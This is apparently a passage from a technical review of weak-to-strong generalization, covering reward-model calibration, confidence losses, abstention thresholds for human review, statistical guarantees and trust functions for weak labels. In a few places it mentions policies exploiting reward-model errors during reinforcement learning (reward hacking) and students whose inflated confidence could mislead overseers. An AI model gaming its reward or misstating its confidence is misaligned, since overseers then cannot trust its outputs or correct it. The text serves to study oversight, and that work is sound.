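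Shum and colleagues avoid this by adding the reward model's score, which is between 0 and 1, to the result of software tests. An attempt that passes gets 1 plus the score, one that fails gets the score alone, and an unfinished one gets the score minus 0.5. Even an overconfident reward model therefore can't rank a failed attempt above one that passed. After reinforcement learning with both signals, the model solved 54.8% of the benchmark's issues, compared with 51.8% with the tests alone.

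### Accuracy of weak-to-strong reward models

Reward modelling was the weakest of the three settings that Burns and colleagues studied. Naive students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on ChatGPT's preference data, and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap between supervisor and student was small. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 70%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap is 61% accurate. At the optimum for α = 0.75, this student would be overconfident by at least 14 percentage points.

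First training the student to predict the conversation text, without the preferences, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Adding early stopping on correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have, brought it to about 30–40%. Training through intermediate model sizes gave no improvement. The confidence loss gave large gains only on the language tasks.

More recent PGRs are far higher, but they come from small models. For example, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor.

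Burns and colleagues assumed that the goal was an accurate reward model. They did not train a policy against it with reinforcement learning, which they listed as future work.

### Calibration and the trained policy

Shum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a reward model's calibration is related to the quality of the policy trained with it. They compared two reward models that improved best-of-n results almost equally, by 4.7% and 4.5%. The first had a third of the second's ECE, and its AUC for separating successful from failed attempts was 0.095 higher. During reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with the first reward model and collapsed with the second.

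In a further experiment, they trained one policy with their final reward model and another with a poorly calibrated one. The table gives both policies' success rates on other sets of tasks.

| Source of the reward | SWE-Bench Live | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward model | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Software tests | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

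The differences are large, but the reward models differed in more than calibration. The poorly calibrated model was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for the final one, and was also worse at distinguishing success from failure. To isolate calibration, researchers could divide a single reward model's log-odds by different temperatures and train one policy with each version. This would change the ECE without changing the order of the scores.

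Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a calibrated reward model gives the same average update to the policy as the true outcomes would. This is false in general. A model that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its reward is the same for good and bad attempts, so the average update is zero. They confuse the success rate of a group with each member's chance of success, as Yao and colleagues do in their calibration theorem.

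A constant reward is the extreme case of a problem described in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The paper proves that if a reward model's scores vary too little across the starting policy's answers, the true reward rises slowly during training. It also shows that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better teacher. A confident student's larger score differences could therefore speed up training, but if they are all larger by the same factor, an algorithm that standardises rewards, such as GRPO, would cancel the effect.

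Other studies measure the reward model without the policy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% for its best model, compared with 26.7% for the baseline, but accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. Pan and colleagues predict a range for each reward and reduce the influence of answers with a wide range. They claim less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments only show better reward predictions on the least uncertain half of the test cases. They leave broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work.

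### Checks before training a policy

A developer first needs trusted preferences between answers that the starting policy actually writes, with the two answers in random order. *WildReward* (2026) has a simple procedure for such data. It fits Platt scaling to the score differences on half of the pairs and measures ECE on the rest, where its reward model's error was below 3%. With the answers in random order, the intercept can be zero, which leaves a single slope a:

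p = σ(a · (r(A) − r(B))).

If the student has stretched all differences by 1.37, the slope is 0.73, and dividing the intended β by 0.73 corrects the error. This works only if the slope is similar for all kinds of pairs, so the developer should also fit the slope separately for pairs where the supervisor's label is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the earlier example, the slope is 0.14 for the near-tie and 0.63 for the clearer preference, so no single β is right for both. Even 100 trusted judgements on near-ties give a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 0.55 from 0.80. If the slopes differ this much, the developer should use a bounded reward or a naive student, and test either one the same way.

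The developer can next check whether cosmetic changes affect the student's scores more than errors do, by taking correct answers, introducing an error into one copy of each and adding headings, length or a stock phrase to another, then comparing how far the scores move. In a related test, *InfAlign* (2024) added phrases such as "Sure" to preferred answers in training and to rejected answers in testing, and its calibrated models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones. The paper uses "calibrated" to mean that scores match an answer's rank among answers to the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that low ECE has this benefit.

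Best-of-n sampling can test a reward model under optimization pressure without a full reinforcement learning run. The developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, and trusted judges rate the picks. If quality stops rising or falls as n grows, reinforcement learning will probably exploit the same reward model errors. Shum and colleagues saw such declines in some reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. A good result doesn't guarantee that training will go well, though, because two of their reward models had nearly equal best-of-n gains but led to opposite outcomes in training.

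The last check is a short training run, with trusted judges rating the policy's answers at regular intervals. If the learned reward keeps rising while the ratings fall, the developer should stop and collect new trusted preferences on the current policy's answers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) evaluates weak-to-strong reward models under this kind of shift in preferences. In an experiment where correct labels exist, the ceiling model can replace the judges. A comparison between naive and confident students should use policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the policies instead share the same β, the confident student's larger scores push its policy further from the starting model, so the comparison would partly measure the difference in optimization pressure.

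## Deciding when the student should abstain or a human should review

A reward model's scores affect every answer the chat model writes. In other uses, a person can check some of the student's answers individually, and the student's confidence determines which ones. The student abstains on those cases, meaning it hands them to the person instead of deciding them itself.

### The cost of a review

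Suppose the student is right with probability c, a wrong answer costs L and a review costs r. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − c) · L. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − c) · L > r, or equivalently c < 1 − r/L.

With an error cost of 5 and a review cost of 1, a person should see every answer with a probability below 0.80.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 items, the student is right on 95% of one group of 400, 85% of another 400, and 55% of the remaining 200.

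| Policy | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 170 | 850 |
| Review the 200 hardest items | 200 | 80 | 600 |
| Review the 600 hardest items | 600 | 20 | 700 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A calibrated student reports 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55, so the rule sends the 200 items at 0.55 to review, and the total cost is 600. If a student reports at least 0.80 on every item, the rule sends none, and the total cost is 850. The confidence loss can produce such a student. At its optimum for α = 0.75, the student's confidence falls below 0.80 only where the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability below 0.20. The reviewer would see only the items where the supervisor and student disagree most, even if most of the errors were on other items.

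Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability v, the threshold falls to v − r/L. With v = 0.90, the threshold is 0.70, and reviewing the 200 hardest items is still worthwhile because the total loss is 300, compared with 450 for accepting them. But if the reviewer is only as accurate as a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.50. A student's confidence on a yes/no question never falls below that, so review is never worthwhile. A human reviewer in a weak-to-strong setting therefore needs an advantage that the supervisor lacked when labeling, such as more time or access to outside evidence.

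### Wrong level and wrong order

Suppose the student reports 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 on the three groups. All three values are too high, so the 0.80 rule accepts everything, but they rank the groups correctly. A developer with trusted labels can move the threshold to 0.90 and bring the cost back to 600 without recalibrating the student.

This doesn't take many labels. A random sample of 200 contains about 40 items from the hardest group, where an accuracy of 0.55 has a standard error of 8 points, small enough to show that the group's accuracy is below 0.80. The middle group is closer to the threshold, and its 80 labels have roughly a one-in-ten chance of making it look worth reviewing. Reviewing it by mistake would raise the cost only from 600 to 700.

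No threshold helps if the student's confidence varies but is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Any set of items that a threshold selects then averages 83% accuracy. Each review costs 1 and saves 0.17 · 5 = 0.85, so the lowest-cost policy is to review nothing, at a cost of 850. The optimum of the confidence loss carries this risk because it replaces the student's ordering of questions with the supervisor's. If the student's ordering is lost, the developer needs another signal to choose which items to review, such as a probe or the naive student's confidence.

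### Coverage and selective risk

The harm from each kind of mistake is often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where few people could put a number on the harm from either kind. The paper instead uses two quantities to describe a classifier that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

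| Coverage | Selective risk, order intact | Total cost | Selective risk, order lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 700 | 17% | 940 |
| 80% | 10% | 600 | 17% | 880 |
| 100% | 17% | 850 | 17% | 850 |

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. A student that reports 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 has the same curve as the calibrated one. If a student's confidences no longer rank the cases, its curve is flat. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require only that confidence rank the cases coherently, not that it be a true probability.

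Selective risk is an average over the accepted cases, while the cost rule applies to each case separately. With costs of 5 and 1, an answer is worth accepting if its own chance of error is at most 20%. A team that used 20% as its target for selective risk would accept all 1,000 items, because their average error is 17%, and the total cost would be 850. The right target here is 10%, which the team can find only by calculating the cost at each point on the curve.

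A network can also learn during training when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a classifier together with its abstention rule for a chosen coverage. If the labels came from a weak supervisor, this training would teach the student to abstain where it expects to contradict the supervisor, which is where a stronger student has the most to add.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

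A threshold that gives a 10% error rate among accepted answers in a sample may give 12% in use. Picking the most permissive threshold that meets the target makes this more likely, because it favours thresholds whose error rates were low in the sample by chance.

The usual remedy is to compare the target with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. If the student is wrong on w of the n trusted cases that a threshold accepts, the bound b is the solution of

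P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ w) = δ.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds the upper bound b in at most a fraction δ of possible samples. If a sample of n accepted cases contains no errors, b = 1 − δ^(1/n), so certifying an error rate of at most 10% at δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 accepted cases. If the error rate in the sample is 10%, certifying a true rate of at most 12% requires more than 700.

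A developer who tries many thresholds on the same sample needs to correct for the number tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tests only about log₂ m thresholds for m trusted cases, and divide δ by that number. Their classifier was right on 93.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With δ = 0.001, their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% while covering 79% of the test images, and the measured error rate on those images was 0.92%.

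Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The developer tests them in an order set in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, the strictest threshold must accept enough trusted cases to pass its test, or the procedure stops immediately.

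*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this method to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model isn't confident enough either, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo also falls below its threshold, the system abstains. The paper sets the thresholds with 500 human judgements and δ = 0.1, and repeats the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers.

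| Method | Summaries: coverage | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers: coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, threshold from upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the top row, the threshold equals the target, for example 0.85 for 85% agreement. A calibrated judge would have exceeded the target, because the average accuracy above a threshold is higher than the threshold. This judge was so overconfident on chatbot answers that it almost never reached the target. Using the upper bound fixed this without making the confidences more accurate, but the judge had to abstain on more than a third of the pairs.

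Fewer cases need abstention or human review when confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. To improve this ranking, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with example judgements from a different person, and average the probabilities. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, the AUC for separating GPT-4-turbo's right and wrong judgements rose from 0.64 to 0.72, and its ECE halved.

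A system can also look for evidence before it asks a person to review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again with a separate threshold, and abstains only if it is still too uncertain. With a target of at most 20% errors among accepted verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave accepted verdicts on 7% of one set of questions from memory and 82% with search. The second threshold is needed because searching made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases. At a 5% target, every judge gave accepted verdicts on at most 1% of the same questions.

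Their bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure searches all pairs on the calibration sample for the one with the highest coverage, so they also report a corrected version. If each threshold can take 1,000 values, there are a million pairs, and full correction raises the number of accepted cases without an error needed to certify a 10% error rate from 29 to 160. Their main results show that the error rate averaged over 100 splits stays at or below the target. This is weaker than a guarantee for each split, since many individual splits can exceed the target even when the average is just under it.

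### When the data shift

These guarantees assume that the trusted and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Related methods need only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) warns that a shift in the data can break this condition too, and suggests monitoring for drift and choosing new thresholds when the drift grows too large.

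Some shifts do little harm. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots, tested them on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues kept their old thresholds and repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the top results had changed. The average error rate stayed below the target. In both tests the kind of task stayed the same.

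A change in the mix of cases can invalidate a risk guarantee without affecting the cost rule. In the example, accepting the 0.95 and 0.85 groups gives a selective risk of 10% when the groups are equally large. If 700 of the 800 accepted items come from the 0.85 group, the risk rises to almost 14%. A guarantee of at most 12% risk would then be false, but every accepted item would still be worth accepting at costs of 5 and 1.

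Both fail when the accuracy at a given confidence changes. In the earlier example of the easy and hard tasks, a temperature fitted on the easy task left the student with a confidence of 0.85 on the hard one, where it was right 68% of the time. The 0.80 rule would accept these answers at an expected cost of 1.60 each, compared with 1 for a review. No confidence bound computed on the easy questions can reveal this. Without at least some trusted labels for the hard questions, a developer should send all of those questions to review.

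### A student that confidently contradicts its supervisor

The most important cases for oversight are those where the student disagrees with its supervisor and assigns high confidence to its own answer. The student may have corrected a supervisor error, or training may have led it to assign high confidence to all its answers, whether or not they are correct.

Bayes' rule shows how far an overseer should move. It multiplies the odds of a claim by a ratio, which compares how often the evidence appears when the claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false:

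odds after = odds before · P(evidence | student's answer is right) / P(evidence | supervisor's answer is right).

In the running example, the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The student disagrees with the supervisor on 200 of the 300 questions the supervisor gets wrong and on 50 of the 700 the supervisor gets right. Before seeing the student's answer, the overseer should assign a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7, to the supervisor being wrong. If the student disagrees, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, because disagreement is 9.3 times as common when the supervisor is wrong (67% against 7%). The overseer should make this update from the student's answer alone, before looking at the student's confidence.

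Now suppose the student's confidence is above 0.95 on 60% of the disagreements where it is right, but on only 10% of those where it is wrong. Confidence above 0.95 then multiplies the odds that the student is right by 6, raising the probability to 0.96. Lower confidence multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.90, reducing the probability to 0.64.

If training has instead pushed the student's confidence above 0.95 on every disagreement, the ratio is 1, and the overseer's estimate should stay at 0.80. An overseer who takes a reported 0.98 literally would expect one in 50 such answers to be wrong, but one in five would be.

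| Student's confidence on disagreements | Probability the student is right | Best action at costs of 5 and 1 | Cost per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, above 0.95 (half the cases) | 0.96 | Accept | 60 for both kinds together |
| Informative, lower (the other half) | 0.64 | Review | |
| High on every disagreement | 0.80 | Accepting and reviewing cost the same | 100 |

At the optimum of the confidence loss, α and the supervisor's probability determine the student's confidence. An overseer who already knows the supervisor's probability therefore learns nothing more from the student's confidence, and treating it as new evidence would count the supervisor's doubts twice.

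The supervisor's certainty about the particular question still matters. Suppose the supervisor is calibrated and gives its answer a probability of 0.95, and the ratios above also hold for such questions. The student's disagreement then raises the probability that the student's answer is correct from 0.05 to only 0.33, so if the student's confidence is uninformative, the overseer should still favour the supervisor. If the student's high confidence is informative, it raises the probability further, to 0.75, which is enough to favour the student's answer but not to accept it without a review.

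A developer can estimate these ratios by collecting trusted labels for disagreements. With 100 labels for confident disagreements and 100 for the rest, accuracies of 0.96 and 0.64 have standard errors of 2 and 5 percentage points, so the difference would be obvious. If the two accuracies are about the same, reviewers should not see the student's confidence, because it could sway them without indicating whether the student is right.

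### Students that hedge

A defender of the confidence loss could reply that underconfidence can also lead to poor review decisions. A naive student that keeps its supervisor's average confidence may report confidence below 0.80 on all 1,000 items in the review example. The rule then sends every item to review at a cost of 1,000, which is 150 more than accepting every answer from the overconfident student. The comparison reverses if an error costs 10, because accepting everything then costs 1,700 while reviewing everything still costs 1,000.

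Hedging can also hide correct disagreement. Suppose the student in the running example disagrees with its supervisor on the same 250 questions but reports only 0.55 confidence in each answer. An overseer might reasonably treat these as near-ties and keep the supervisor's answers, which would leave 200 errors, compared with 50 if the overseer followed the student. The damage is greater if imitation has made the student switch to the supervisor's answer, because the overseer then sees no disagreement.

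I find this reply convincing as an argument against relying on naive training, but it doesn't show that a confident student's reported confidence is any more useful. If the right confidence is 0.80, trusted labels can correct a report of 0.55 as easily as one of 0.98, but restoring a disagreement that training has erased takes a new training run. So if the confidence loss preserves more correct disagreements, it is worth using for the answers, and the developer can use trusted labels to estimate how much to trust them.

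### Estimating what the student knows

Two recent methods make a similar decision during training, when choosing which labels to trust. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate whether the student already knows the answer to each question. They take a separate dataset with correct labels, record which questions the strong model gets right, and train that model to predict whether it will get a question right. They call its prediction P(IK), for "I know". When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

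Tests of the method used a 14-billion-parameter student that learned P(IK) from ARC, a set of science questions. The table gives the PGR with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| P(IK) learned but not used to choose labels | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

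The full method beat the confidence loss on all three datasets, and again with GPT-2 as the supervisor. With GPT-2 on BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student below its supervisor, at a PGR of −10.8%, while the selective method reached 14.9%. The differences are smaller in accuracy than in PGR. On SciQ, the 11-point lead in the table is 1.1 percentage points in accuracy.

Selection accounts for only part of the gain. Learning P(IK) without using it to choose labels beat naive training on every dataset, by almost 20 points of PGR on SciQ. This variant had access to correct labels from ARC, which the naive student and the student trained with the confidence loss did not. The difference between the third and fourth rows is a fairer estimate of what selective labelling contributes, although the full method also smooths the labels.

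The method depends on both how P(IK) ranks answers and its absolute value. Whether a fixed cut-off of 0.8 makes sense depends on the supervisor's accuracy. The 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor is right on 83.8% of SciQ questions, so if P(IK) is calibrated, a student's answer at 0.81 is less reliable than the average weak label it replaces. GPT-2 is right on only 64.7%, so an answer at 0.75 would be more reliable than its average label, but the method rejects it. Comparing P(IK) with the supervisor's calibrated confidence would be more sensible. Lang and colleagues don't report whether P(IK) is calibrated.

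They do report P(IK)'s ranking quality, which depends heavily on the task. P(IK) trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, but only 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. That is slightly worse than guessing, and P(IK) trained on GSM8K itself scored 0.69. If P(IK) is mistakenly above the cut-off, the student is trained on its own wrong answer, which is the same effect as the second term of the confidence loss.

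### Learning which weak labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, assess the supervisor's labels instead of the student's knowledge. A small network uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer to predict whether that answer is correct. The network is trained on a labelled dataset, then scores the supervisor's answers on a different, unlabelled one. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

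Recovery, unlike PGR, is measured from the untrained student's performance, so 0% means no gain from training and 100% means the same gain as from correct labels. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter student recovered 12% with randomly chosen weak labels, 18% with the labels the supervisor was most confident in, and 96% with the trusted labels. The differences were smaller for other students. A 14-billion-parameter student, for example, recovered 87%, 83% and 101%, respectively.

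The 96% figure should be treated with caution. About four fifths of its advantage over random labels comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the trust function had an AUC of 1.000. The trust function did almost as well on both parts of ARC, but had AUCs of only 0.78 and 0.69 on the other two benchmarks. The near-perfect scores suggest that it had been trained on those questions and their answers. Its training data included about 100,000 examples labelled as MMLU. This matches the size of MMLU's auxiliary training set, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

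The chess results don't have this problem, because the trust function was trained on separate puzzles. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on trusted labels, 38.1% after training on random weak labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of correct labels. In another model family, trusted labels were still the best weak labels, but the largest student solved only 41.5% of puzzles with them, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

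The main experiments keep a fixed number of labels, so they use only the order of the trust scores. This explains why filtering worked in mathematics, where students recovered 89–92% even though the scores had an ECE of around 0.1. By contrast, a trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an ECE of only 0.034 but an AUC of 0.556. Filtering by its scores would be little better than choosing labels at random, because their order was almost uninformative even though their average level was nearly right.

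The filter also keeps easy questions more often than hard ones. In mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, it kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems but only 37 of 957 in a harder group. Fewer than a fifth of those 37 labels were correct. A student trained on the filtered labels therefore gets few hard problems, most of them mislabelled.

If the developer doesn't know how many labels to keep, Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the share of wrong labels to choose a threshold. On chess, with 3,000 trusted labels and a target of 10%, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. But this version of the bound doesn't correct for the procedure having tried 3,000 thresholds. With a full correction, the lowest possible bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the target.

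Much of this difficulty comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than the exact binomial bound when errors are rare. At the chosen threshold, about 474 trusted labels passed, with at most 24 errors, and the exact bound for those numbers is below 7%. Fixed-sequence testing with the exact bound would probably have certified a threshold at least as permissive, without correcting for the number of thresholds tried.
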